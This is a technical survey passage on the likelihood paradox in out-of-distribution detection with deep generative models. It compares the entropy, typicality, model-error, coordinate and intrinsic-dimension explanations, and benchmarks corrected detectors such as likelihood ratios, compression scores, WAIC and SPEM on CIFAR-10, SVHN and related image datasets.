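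The main weakness of the argument is that nobody knows KL(Q‖P) for photographs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume that both sources can produce the same images, which keeps the divergence from being infinite, but they don't estimate its size, and they note that entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Li and colleagues' compressor stores CIFAR-10 at 2.37 bits per dimension, so the entropy gap can't be larger than that. If KL(Q‖P) is larger than the gap, a perfect model ranks SVHN below CIFAR-10 on average.

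Even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would assign noisy SVHN images lower likelihoods, on average, than clean CIFAR-10 images, so the reversal seen when noise is added to SVHN doesn't show whether the model is at fault. Kim and Yoon prove a lower bound on how far the average log-likelihood of clean training images exceeds that of noisy unfamiliar ones, using the entropy of the noise and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. The noise that made their detection of SVHN nearly perfect has a standard deviation of about 2.6 grey levels and an entropy of 3.4 bits per dimension. Images with this noise added must have at least that much entropy, while CIFAR-10 has at most 2.37 bits per dimension.

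### High density outside the typical set

The Gaussian example also shows how a source can almost never produce the points to which it gives the highest density. The typical set of P contains the points whose negative log-density is close to the entropy:

|−log p(x) − H(P)| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, this becomes ½ |‖x‖² − d| ≤ ε, which describes the thin shell, about 55.4 from the centre when d = 3,072, that contains nearly all samples from P. Samples from Q lie at about 27.7, far inside the shell.

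At a distance of 27.7 from the centre, the density of P is about 10^500 times its density in the shell. But halving every distance in 3,072 dimensions reduces a region's volume by a factor of about 10^925, so the chance that a sample from P falls within 27.7 of the centre is below e^−977, or 10^−424, where 977 is the KL divergence given in the table.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose that the same thing happens with images. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives high scores to pictures of house numbers but never generates anything that looks like them. Their FashionMNIST model scored an all-black image higher than any other input but never generated one. They therefore suggest flagging images whose scores are too far above or below the training average.

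Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian do concentrate in a thin shell, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody has proved the same for distributions as general as that of natural images. The results they know of cover only special classes of distribution. The likelihoods of photographs vary widely, which suggests that their typical set is nothing like a thin shell.

A point in the typical set isn't necessarily normal either. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sequence that repeats two numbers, a and b, with a² + b² = 2. Its 3,072 values have a squared length of exactly 3,072, so it sits in the middle of the Gaussian's shell, although independent random values would essentially never repeat like that. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that an unfamiliar source can also get ordinary scores when the difference in entropy and the KL divergence cancel. In the Gaussian example,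 this happens if we also move the centre of Q by 0.866 in every coordinate, because the entropy difference and the KL divergence are then both 0.693 nats per dimension.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that preferring the typical set is arbitrary. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.75. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads. The all-heads sequence is 3^25 (about 850 billion) times as probable as any one sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one such sequence in the typical set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability. A small set that contains nearly all the probability can therefore include or exclude the all-heads sequence.

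A run of 100 heads is still suspicious because another source, such as a two-headed coin, would explain it better. The density of P alone can't show this. Detecting it requires the ratio q(x)/p(x), which measures how much better the other source explains the observation, and therefore some idea of what that source might be. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the other source is unrestricted, every test does no better than guessing against some alternatives.

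### The case for model error

The main claim of Zhang and colleagues is that the inversion comes from errors in the model. They consider it reasonable to assume that the source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, even in infinitely many draws. This means that the supports of the two sources (the sets of images they can produce) don't overlap. Under this assumption, a perfect model gives every house number a density of zero and every CIFAR-10 image a positive density, so its AUROC is 1.

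Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may be part of the problem. If the supports don't overlap and the model is perfect, KL(Q‖M) is infinite and the average score of the unfamiliar images is minus infinity. Real models don't behave this way.

Such an error can leave test scores almost unchanged, as in the earlier mixture of a CIFAR-10 model and an SVHN model. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a familiar source that produces each of a million images equally often and an unfamiliar source of 10,000 other images. If a model moves 1% of its probability to the unfamiliar images, each of them gets a probability of 10⁻⁶, while each familiar image keeps 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The unfamiliar images are then more likely than the familiar ones, but the average negative log-likelihood on familiar images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats. With 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% is enough,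 and the increase is 0.0001 nats.

With photographs, the misplaced probability could be far smaller. Encoding SVHN's house-number images takes 0.33 more bits per dimension with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 than with one trained on SVHN, so KL(Q‖M) is at least 1,020 bits per image. If house-number images were all about equally common and scored about the same, the CIFAR-10 model would give them a total probability of at most about 2^−1,020, or 10^−307, which would explain why nobody has seen it generate one.

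Zhang and colleagues also argue that overlapping supports have implausible consequences. No test could then separate the two sources perfectly, and an inaccurate model could detect unfamiliar images better than a perfect one. To show the second consequence, they treated a published Glow as the true source and trained another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The new model fit worse than the true density, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected CelebA images better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

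Neither of these consequences is a reason to think that the supports of photograph collections are disjoint. The two Gaussians overlap everywhere, yet a test designed with knowledge of both, using only the distance from the centre, is wrong less than once in 10^156 cases. An inaccurate model can be the better detector if its errors happen to lower the scores of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones.

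The assumption also has to hold exactly. Suppose the source of CIFAR-10 produces a house number, distributed as in SVHN, with some tiny frequency ε. CIFAR-10 comes from a huge web collection, so a labelling mistake could let one through. KL(Q‖P) is then at most log₂(1/ε), and the inversion persists in a perfect model if this bound is smaller than the entropy gap. A gap of only 0.1 bits per dimension is 307 bits per image, so one house number in 10^92 draws would be enough to preserve the inversion. The 50,000 training images contain no house numbers, but this rules out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 1 in 17,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test their assumption.

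### What training noise does to the supports

Noise added during training can make disjoint supports overlap. Uniform dequantization does not, because it spreads each 8-bit image over its own unit cube. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and Le Lan and Dinh (2020) observe in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the slightest amount on either source gives every point in pixel space a positive density. Some recent flows train with such noise, so the premise of disjoint supports is strictly false for the densities they learn.

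But a positive density can still be extremely low. Let the noise have standard deviation s, and let r be the root-mean-square difference between a house number and the closest image that the clean source can produce. At that point, the density of the noisy source is at most that of a Gaussian at distance r per colour value, so its log₂ per dimension is no more than

−log₂ s − 1.33 − 0.72 r²/s²

Noisy CIFAR-10 images score at least −log₂ s − 2.05 − 2.37 on average, where 2.05 + log₂ s is the entropy of the noise and 2.37 is the compressor's figure for the clean images. The house number scores lower whenever r exceeds about 2.1 s, which is 2.1 grey levels per colour value when the noise is one grey level. Two unrelated photographs differ by far more. Gaussian noise therefore weakens Zhang and colleagues' conclusion less than it weakens the wording of their argument. A perfect model of the noisy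 images still ranks house numbers last if the clean source never produces anything close to one.

### Densities depend on coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether an object is unusual shouldn't depend on how someone records it, as long as the record keeps all the information. Under their principle, an anomaly detector with unlimited data and a perfect model should give the same result after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. Density thresholds violate this principle because stretching a region lowers its density.

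In one dimension, a change of coordinates f turns the density p(x) into p(x)/|f′(x)|. If f is the cumulative distribution function F, which gives the probability of a value below x, its slope is p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. Under a standard Gaussian, for example, the density at 0 is 7.4 times the density at 2. F moves these points to 0.5 and 0.977, where the density is 1. A threshold on the density can no longer separate the centre from the tail, and neither can typicality, because every point is equally typical.

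The same construction works for images if one transforms each colour value with its cumulative distribution given the values before it. One can also choose any ranking in advance. Let s(x) be a positive, continuous function that stays above some positive number. Keep all the coordinates except the last, x_D, and replace that one by

∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

The volume changes by a factor of p(x)/s(x), so the new density is s(x). Changing one coordinate out of 3,072 can therefore reverse the density ranking of all images. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a change of coordinates can swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution.

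That transformation is contrived, but ordinary ones also change the relative densities of images. Suppose a camera records the square root of brightness rather than brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. This multiplies the density at brightness x by 2√x, which is 0.4 for x = 0.04 and 1.6 for x = 0.64. An image with brightness 0.64 everywhere therefore gains 2 bits per dimension relative to one with brightness 0.04 everywhere, almost twice SVHN's lead over CIFAR-10.

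Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero remains zero under any of these transformations. If images of house numbers lie outside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, no change of coordinates can give them a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, so the two papers again differ in their assumptions about the support.

### What remains for 8-bit images

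The argument loses most of its force when applied to finished image files. An 8-bit image has a probability, not a density, and relabelling images doesn't change probabilities:

P(f(X) = f(x)) = P(X = x)

for any invertible f. Saving a dataset in another lossless format, or reordering its colour values, leaves the ranking under the true distribution exactly as it was. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to 8-bit images and still shows the inversion, so the choice of coordinates after recording can't be the whole explanation.

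An image's probability still depends on choices made before and during recording. If the camera takes the square root of brightness before rounding to 256 levels, dark shades get finer steps, so each exact dark image becomes less probable. Dropping the lowest bit of every colour value merges up to 2^3,072 images into one and adds their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction doesn't carry over directly to discrete data, but point out that the choice of categories is just as arbitrary.

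The paper gives an example with single pixels. One pixel in about 1,000 is pure white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are spread evenly over 1,000 shades of near-black. (The paper states the share of white as 1001⁻³, but the densities it reports require 1/1001.) White is as probable as any one shade of near-black. A threshold on probability flags only the dark grey pixels, which look almost black, while a person would pick out the white ones. People group the 1,000 dark shades together and compare white with the whole group. Similarly, someone who calls a house number improbable in CIFAR-10 means that images of house numbers are rare as a group, though each such image can still have a high probability.

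A ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Taking the ratio also cancels the entropy H(Q) from the average score, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest this as a reason why detectors based on likelihood ratios often work better. Le Lan and Dinh add that the second density is an explicit guess about what anomalies look like.

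### Regions with few dimensions

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* how a good model can give simple images a high density but almost no total probability. They measure simplicity by local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which images can vary around a given image. A set of single-colour images has a dimension of at most three, while textured photographs can vary in many more ways.

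Their example is a model in three dimensions with two Gaussian components. The main component has standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third, so it resembles a thin sheet. The other has standard deviation σ in only one direction and ε in two, so it resembles a thread. It lies far from the sheet and has a tiny weight δ. The density at the centre of the thread exceeds that at the centre of the sheet when, approximately,

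ε < σδ

With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, only one sample in 1,000 comes from the thread, but the thread's density is 10 times the sheet's because its volume is 10,000 times smaller. With images, the difference in dimension can be much larger. Each lost dimension divides the volume by σ/ε, so if σ/ε = 10, a region with 100 fewer dimensions has a volume 10^100 times smaller.

This also explains why the inversion occurs in one direction only. If a model trained on simple images gave complex ones a high density, the large volume of the complex region would contain a lot of probability, and the model would generate complex images. A model that fits well can't do this, but one trained on complex images can give simple images a high density using very little of its total probability, because they occupy a small volume.

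The explanation shows that a spike is possible, but not why it should fall on photographs of house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues account for this by relying on Kirichenko and colleagues and Schirrmeister and colleagues, who found that convolutional flows mostly learn local patterns, which photographs of house numbers share with other photographs.

Kamkari and colleagues' measurements agree with the theory. MNIST digits have higher likelihoods but lower estimated dimensions than clothing under a flow trained on FashionMNIST. However, a flow's Jacobian formally has full rank, so the true dimension under the flow is 3,072 for every 32×32 colour image. They therefore estimate dimension by counting the directions that the map from latent space to images stretches by more than a threshold. No single threshold worked for all datasets, so they set it to match another estimator on the training images.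 For diffusion models, they adapted an estimator whose values differ greatly from those of established ones, and they suggest that only the ranking of the values matters.

The flow measurement is also partly circular, because the estimated dimension and the likelihood both depend on these same stretching factors. The volume term in the likelihood is minus the sum of their logarithms, and in Glow this term largely determines the ranking of images. An image with many small factors will therefore tend to have both a low estimated dimension and a high likelihood, so finding the two together supports the explanation less than two independent measurements would.

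### Perfect models of other sources

Every generative model is a perfect density model of its own samples, so we can study perfect models, though not perfect models of photographs. Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gives its own samples notably lower likelihoods than it gives MNIST digits, and they report similar results for colour images. A model can therefore assign higher likelihoods to images from outside its distribution even when its density has no error, at least when the data source resembles a trained flow.

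A fitted Gaussian, which poses no training difficulties, shows that a model can assign higher densities to other images than to its own samples. The average log-density that a Gaussian assigns to a dataset depends only on the dataset's mean and covariance, so samples from a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 have the same average log-density as the training images. Wang and colleagues fitted such a Gaussian, and it gives SVHN higher densities than CIFAR-10. It must therefore also give SVHN higher densities on average than its own samples, even though it models those samples perfectly.

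Kamkari and colleagues' result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' emphasis on poor fit, although Kamkari and colleagues think the two conflict. The model with a million familiar images behaves in the same way, and it does so because it departs from the true source. It usually generates familiar images, each with a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, but gives every unfamiliar image a higher probability of 10⁻⁶, so its own samples usually score below the unfamiliar images.

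### Which arguments exclude each other

The arguments make different assumptions about the density of house numbers under the true source of CIFAR-10.

| Argument | Assumed true density of unfamiliar images | Would a perfect model show the inversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Positive, with KL(Q‖P) below the entropy gap | Yes, on average |
| Typical sets, applied to the true source | Higher than for most samples from P | Yes |
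| Model error | Zero | No |
| Coordinates | Positive | Depends on the coordinates, or on how the images were recorded |
| Intrinsic dimension | Zero or nearly zero | Not if it is zero; the spike is then an error in the model |

The model-error argument rules out the claim that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would score SVHN higher, whether that claim rests on entropy or on typical sets. The entropy equation still holds for any model that gives the images a positive density. Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 proposal can also hold when the model is wrong, because it concerns the model's own typical set.

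The intrinsic-dimension explanation is consistent with both sides. Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues about the supports, finding it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But their geometry also satisfies the entropy equation. In the sheet-and-thread example, the thread's entropy is log(σ/ε) = 9.2 nats lower than the sheet's, and its KL divergence from the whole model is log(1/δ) = 6.9 nats. The difference of 2.3 nats corresponds to the factor of 10 in density.

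The coordinates argument is compatible with any explanation that allows a positive density, but it limits the claims such an explanation can support for continuous data. Entropy gaps and typical sets change with the coordinates, while KL divergences don't. So the statement that SVHN has lower entropy than CIFAR-10 has a fixed meaning for 8-bit files, but for continuous images it is true only in particular coordinates, normally those of the pixel values.

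## Detection benchmarks for corrected likelihood scores

Most proposed detectors keep the density model and combine its likelihood with a second measurement. This correction can make detection worse, because plain likelihood already works when the training images are simpler than the unfamiliar ones, as with a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. A useful correction has to reverse the ranking where plain likelihood fails while still detecting unfamiliar images in cases like this one.

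### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide the likelihood by that of a second model, trained on damaged images. They think of an image as a background plus a meaningful part. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels in the ratio. The method has four steps:

1. Train a PixelCNN++ on the in-distribution images.
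2. Make a copy of the training set in which each colour value has a chance μ of changing to a random value.
3. Train a second PixelCNN++ on the copy, optionally with a penalty of strength λ on large weights.
4. Score a new image by log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is the second model, and flag low scores.

The background strongly affects the likelihood of greyscale images. Under a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, an image's log-likelihood has a correlation of 0.85 with its share of pure black pixels. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC for detecting MNIST images from 0.089 to 0.994, averaged over ten training runs. With CIFAR-10 as training data, it raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931, compared with 0.946 for an ensemble of 20 ordinary classifiers, which need class labels. On bacterial DNA, it raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755.

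The parameters μ and λ need tuning, and Ren and colleagues tuned them on a third dataset. For FashionMNIST, they used NotMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces. In the run they report, the best of nine parameter combinations detected NotMNIST with an AUROC of only 0.798, and six scored below 0.5.

They also tuned the model without real outliers, using training images with 2% of their values changed instead. This led them to choose μ = 0.1 and λ = 100, which gave an AUROC of 0.958 for MNIST. The same setting gave 0.414 for NotMNIST in the tuning run, so a background model that works very well for one kind of unfamiliar image can be worse than guessing for another.

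### Why entropy cancels on average

Let Q be the source of the incoming images, M the main model and B the background model. By the entropy decomposition, the average log-likelihoods are −H(Q) − KL(Q‖M) and −H(Q) − KL(Q‖B). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

average ratio score = KL(Q‖B) − KL(Q‖M)

The entropy of the incoming images cancels out of the average score, so low entropy alone no longer raises it. The average now depends on how much better the main model fits the images than the background model does.

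The PixelCNN++ of Ren and colleagues scores 3.20 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on SVHN. If a background model scored 4.00 and 2.50, the main model's score would be lower by 0.80 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and by 0.35 on SVHN, and the likelihood ratio would rank the two correctly. If the background model instead scored 3.60 on SVHN, the difference there would be 1.45, and the ranking would be wrong again. Cancelling the entropy removes one cause of the inversion, but the detector still needs a background model that fits unfamiliar images about as well as the main model does.

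### Subtracting the size of a compressed file

Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary lossless compressor in place of the second network. If L(x) is the size of the compressed image in bits per dimension, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

and high values indicate OOD images. (They write it without D because they already measure the log-likelihood per dimension.) A compressor that needs n bits for an image in effect gives it a probability of 2^−n, so S is also a log-ratio of two models.

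Suppose that FLIF stores a CIFAR-10 photograph in 1,590 bytes, or 4.14 bits per dimension, and the density model gives it 2.92 bits per dimension. Then S is 2.92 − 4.14 = −1.22. If FLIF stores an image of a house number in 960 bytes, or 2.50 bits per dimension, and the model gives it 2.00, then S is −0.50. The house number has the higher likelihood, but S ranks it as more anomalous because the model improves on FLIF by much less.

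The table shows AUROCs for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with three compressors.

| Images tested | Likelihood | S with PNG | S with JPEG 2000 | S with FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
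| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | – | – | 0.618 |

For constant colours, MNIST, FashionMNIST and random noise, S has an AUROC above 0.99 with all three compressors. The choice of compressor still acts like a parameter, although Serrà and colleagues describe the score as parameter-free. JPEG 2000 gives the best result for SVHN but the worst for CelebA. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for MNIST is 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG 2000.

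The score in the last row should be close to 0.5, since its images come from the same source as the training data. It is higher because Serrà and colleagues compare each dataset with the CIFAR-10 images used to train the model. Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 therefore reflects overfitting.

They also report that larger Glow models detect better, with the AUROC for SVHN rising from 0.783 to 0.950 when the number of layers doubles. They label both figures as PNG results, but in their comparison of compressors, 0.950 is the FLIF figure and PNG gives 0.787. The increase probably comes from the change of compressor rather than the larger model.

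Their units are also uncertain. They say they measure likelihoods in bits per dimension, and they list an average of 2.21 for PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 test images, which would beat the best diffusion model's 2.35. If the figure is in nats, it equals 3.19 bits, a normal score for this network. If they then subtracted file sizes in bits from likelihoods in nats, file size would have 1.44 times its intended weight.

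### Does the corrected score still favour simple images?

Lu and colleagues argue that the complexity correction can move a detector's decision boundary without removing the preference for simple images. They combined Glow's score with JPEG file size and ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the combined score. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity and 0.98 with the likelihoods of PixelCNN++.

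Lu and colleagues don't give a formula for the combined score, and its correlation with JPEG simplicity is suspiciously high. Uncorrected PixelCNN++ likelihoods correlate with JPEG simplicity at only 0.90, and a correction that works against simplicity would normally lower the correlation. Lu and colleagues define their JPEG measure as the negative of the file size, so larger values mean simpler images. Adding this measure to the log-likelihood would reward simplicity a second time, whereas Serrà and colleagues add the file size itself.

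The published results for S also make it hard to accept the criticism that S favours simple images. S ranks constant colours and MNIST digits as more anomalous than CIFAR-10 images and separates them almost perfectly. A better criticism is that S can overcorrect, as it did for the complex images of LSUN in Cai and Li's results.

### Typicality tests for batches and single images

Nalisnick and colleagues designed their typicality test for a batch of M images from one source. It flags scores that are unusually high or low. The test first computes the average negative log-likelihood of the training set. It then draws 50 random batches of M held-out images and measures how far each batch's average lies from the training average. The 99th percentile of these distances is the threshold for new batches.

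The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged with Glow.

| Trained on | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because the average of M independent scores has a standard deviation √M times smaller than that of a single score. Under the first Glow model discussed earlier, SVHN scored 1.075 bits per dimension better than CIFAR-10. If single scores within each dataset have a standard deviation of about 0.55, which would fit the reported AUROCs, this difference is about 2 standard deviations for one image and 6 for the average of ten.

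The test's success provides little evidence about typical sets themselves. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried Student's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, and it flagged 44% of the SVHN pairs and all batches of ten. Any test that detects differences in either direction would benefit from the averaging.

Testing images in batches doesn't help when two datasets have nearly the same average score. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even in batches of 150. With a Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR images had an average score closer to the training average than new faces did. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST images almost the same scores as clothing, and the test flagged 1% of NotMNIST batches of 25. Another practical problem is that unfamiliar images may arrive one at a time, mixed with familiar ones.

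For a single image, the natural typicality test measures how far the image's log-likelihood is from the training average. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.845 for SVHN using this distance, compared with 0.083 using plain likelihood. For CelebA, however, the AUROC fell from 0.621 to 0.458. The faces had slightly lower likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 test images on average, which a one-sided likelihood test can detect. But their likelihoods also tended to be closer to the training average, so the distance test ranked them as more typical than the CIFAR-10 images.

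### Penalizing disagreement between models

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train several models from different random starting points and penalize images on which they disagree. WAIC is the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a statistic for estimating how well a model will predict new data. Their version is

WAIC(x) = average over models of log p(x) − variance over models of log p(x)

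and low values indicate OOD images. With five Glows trained on CIFAR-10, the method reached an AUROC of 1.000 for SVHN and 0.997 for CelebA, according to the comparison by Serrà and colleagues. For models trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for MNIST was 0.766.

Choi and colleagues were puzzled by this success. They fitted ensembles of Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian and found that WAIC, like the likelihood, is highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall. WAIC should therefore fail for the same reason as the likelihood. With real images, they found that the distance of latent points from the centre varied more between Glow models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. This extra variation lowers WAIC for unfamiliar images.

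Two other groups failed to reproduce the WAIC result. Ren and colleagues used five PixelCNN++ models and obtained AUROCs of 0.146 for SVHN and 0.221 for MNIST. Nalisnick and colleagues used five Glows and found that SVHN's WAIC scores overlapped with CIFAR-10's or were higher. Matching the original optimizer and stopping rule made no difference.

One possible reason is that WAIC depends on the units, because it subtracts a variance in squared nats from an average in nats. SVHN's lead of about 3,300 bits is 2,290 nats, so an extra variance of 2,290 squared nats cancels it. The models' scores for an SVHN image then need a standard deviation of about 48 nats, or only 0.023 bits per dimension. If everything is computed in bits per dimension, the lead is 1.075 and the standard deviation has to exceed 1 to cancel it. Even with the same units, small differences in how much the models' scores vary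 could decide the result.

### Reconstruction bias and intrinsic dimension

VAEs have an additional bias in their reconstruction term. A common decoder for grey images outputs a number m between 0 and 1 for each pixel and scores the true brightness x by

x log₂ m + (1 − x) log₂(1 − m)

The best possible output is m = x, which scores −1 bit for a mid-grey pixel and 0 for a black or white one. Even with perfect reconstruction, a mid-grey image of 784 pixels therefore scores 784 bits below a black one. Subtracting the score of a perfect reconstruction removes this difference and leaves only the penalty for the decoder's errors. Chauhan and colleagues (2022) proposed bias corrections for VAE likelihoods. Correcting the bias from pixel intensity would still leave an advantage for images that are easy to reconstruct.

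Kamkari and colleagues' geometric explanation leads to a test that classifies an image as in-distribution only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough. The dimension requirement rejects images with a high likelihood but a low dimension, such as points on the thread in the sheet-and-thread example.

This test needs no outside compressor, but it can't detect OOD images that match the training data in both likelihood and dimension. It is also harder to summarize with an AUROC, which assumes a single threshold. Choosing the best pair of thresholds for each false alarm rate would require OOD images.

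### Adding more noise to less familiar images

In 2026, Kim and Yoon turned their observation that slight noise makes SVHN easy to detect into a method. A detector doesn't know in advance which images are OOD, so it can't add noise to those alone. Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), instead decides how much noise to add by comparing each image with the training set:

1. Pass every training image through ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and store its features with unusually large values capped.
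2. For a new image, find λ, the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored ones. Identical directions give λ = 1. (This λ has nothing to do with the weight penalty above.)
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation α(1 − λ) to the image. For the flow called ResFlow they use α = 0.4, with colour values from 0 to 1.
4. Compute the flow's log-likelihood for the noisy image and flag low values.

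An image with λ = 0.95 receives noise of 0.02, or 5 grey levels, and one with λ = 0.75 receives 0.1, or 26 grey levels. Noise of even 2 or 3 grey levels greatly lowers a smooth image's likelihood, so the less similar image will probably score much lower.

Kim and Yoon compared SPEM with older corrections on the same two flows. The table gives five of their ten dataset pairs, with the training data first. Each cell shows the AUROC for ResFlow, then Glow. Osada and colleagues' mixture method fits three Gaussians to the latent term and the PNG size of the training images.

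| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CelebA, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| PNG correction | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.97 | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.34 / 0.97 |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 0.89 / 0.49 | 0.95 / 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.43 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
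| Typicality of the latent distance | 0.93 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.01 / 0.90 |
| Background-model ratio | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.45 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.96 / 0.11 | 0.09 / 0.99 |
| Mixture method | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| SPEM | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Every older correction gives a much lower AUROC than plain likelihood in at least one test. The background-model ratio lowers Glow's AUROC on the easy SVHN and CIFAR-10 pair from 0.99 to 0.11, and the PNG correction lowers it to 0.53. With ResFlow, the background-model ratio works well on this pair but fails on MNIST and FashionMNIST, where it works well with Glow. The mixture method preserves the AUROC on the easy pairs, but with ResFlow it lowers the AUROC for CIFAR-10 and CelebA from 0.63 to 0.41, below the 0.5 expected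 from guessing.

These results may understate how well the ratio method can perform, because Kim and Yoon fixed the share of damaged values at 20% for every pair, whereas Ren and colleagues tuned it for each training set. But a detector that needs tuning for each pair is of limited use against unknown images.

### Where the semantic information enters

SPEM is the only method in the table that does well everywhere, and the only one that uses a network trained on ImageNet. To find out how much the image contributes, Kim and Yoon tested SPEM-noise, which computes λ from the image as SPEM does but gives the flow only the noise. They also tested λ alone, without the flow. The table shows AUROCs for ResFlow.

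| Training data, OOD data | SPEM | SPEM-noise | λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.9915 | 0.9942 | 0.9954 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.9359 | 0.9460 | 0.9530 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.9830 | 0.9876 | 0.9894 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.9206 | 0.9440 | 0.9445 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-100 | 0.9993 | 0.9989 | 0.9990 |

Removing the picture improves the results on the hard pairs, and removing the flow as well improves them slightly more. In SPEM-noise, the flow's input depends on the picture only through the strength of the noise. The standard deviation of 3,072 independent Gaussian values can be estimated from those values to within about 1.3%, so a flow whose likelihood falls steadily with noise will rank the samples almost exactly by λ, as would the sum of the squared noise values.

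The information about what a picture shows therefore comes from ResNet-152's features. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, more than semantic content, determines how a flow ranks images by likelihood. Their noise-only experiment is consistent with this, but any score that falls as noise increases would give the same result, so the experiment can't show why a flow ranks real photographs as it does. They don't claim that SPEM improves on λ alone.

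They also looked for cases where the flow improves detection. In one test, with a ResFlow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, they replaced λ with random numbers that separate the two datasets only weakly (AUROC 0.76). SPEM then reached 0.82. Since the random numbers don't depend on the pictures, the gain must come from the likelihood. But plain likelihood already gives 0.997 on this pair, so combining it with the random numbers makes detection much worse.

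Another test used MNIST-C, which contains MNIST digits corrupted in 15 ways. SPEM was slightly better than λ alone at detecting brightness changes (0.992 vs. 0.983) and slightly worse at detecting enlarged or shrunken digits (0.768 vs. 0.788). Both detected fog almost perfectly but rotation poorly (about 0.62). So using an ImageNet classifier's features doesn't solve the problem in general either, at least for small changes to digits.

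### Weaknesses of the benchmarks

The same dataset pair can be hard in one study and fairly easy in another. MNIST is a standard failure case for models trained on FashionMNIST. Ren and colleagues' PixelCNN++ has an AUROC of 0.089 on this pair, while Kim and Yoon's ResFlow has 0.88 before any correction. Kim and Yoon enlarged the images to 32 × 32 pixels and copied the grey channel three times, which may have changed the fine detail that determines the score. Improvements over plain likelihood are therefore hard to compare between papers.

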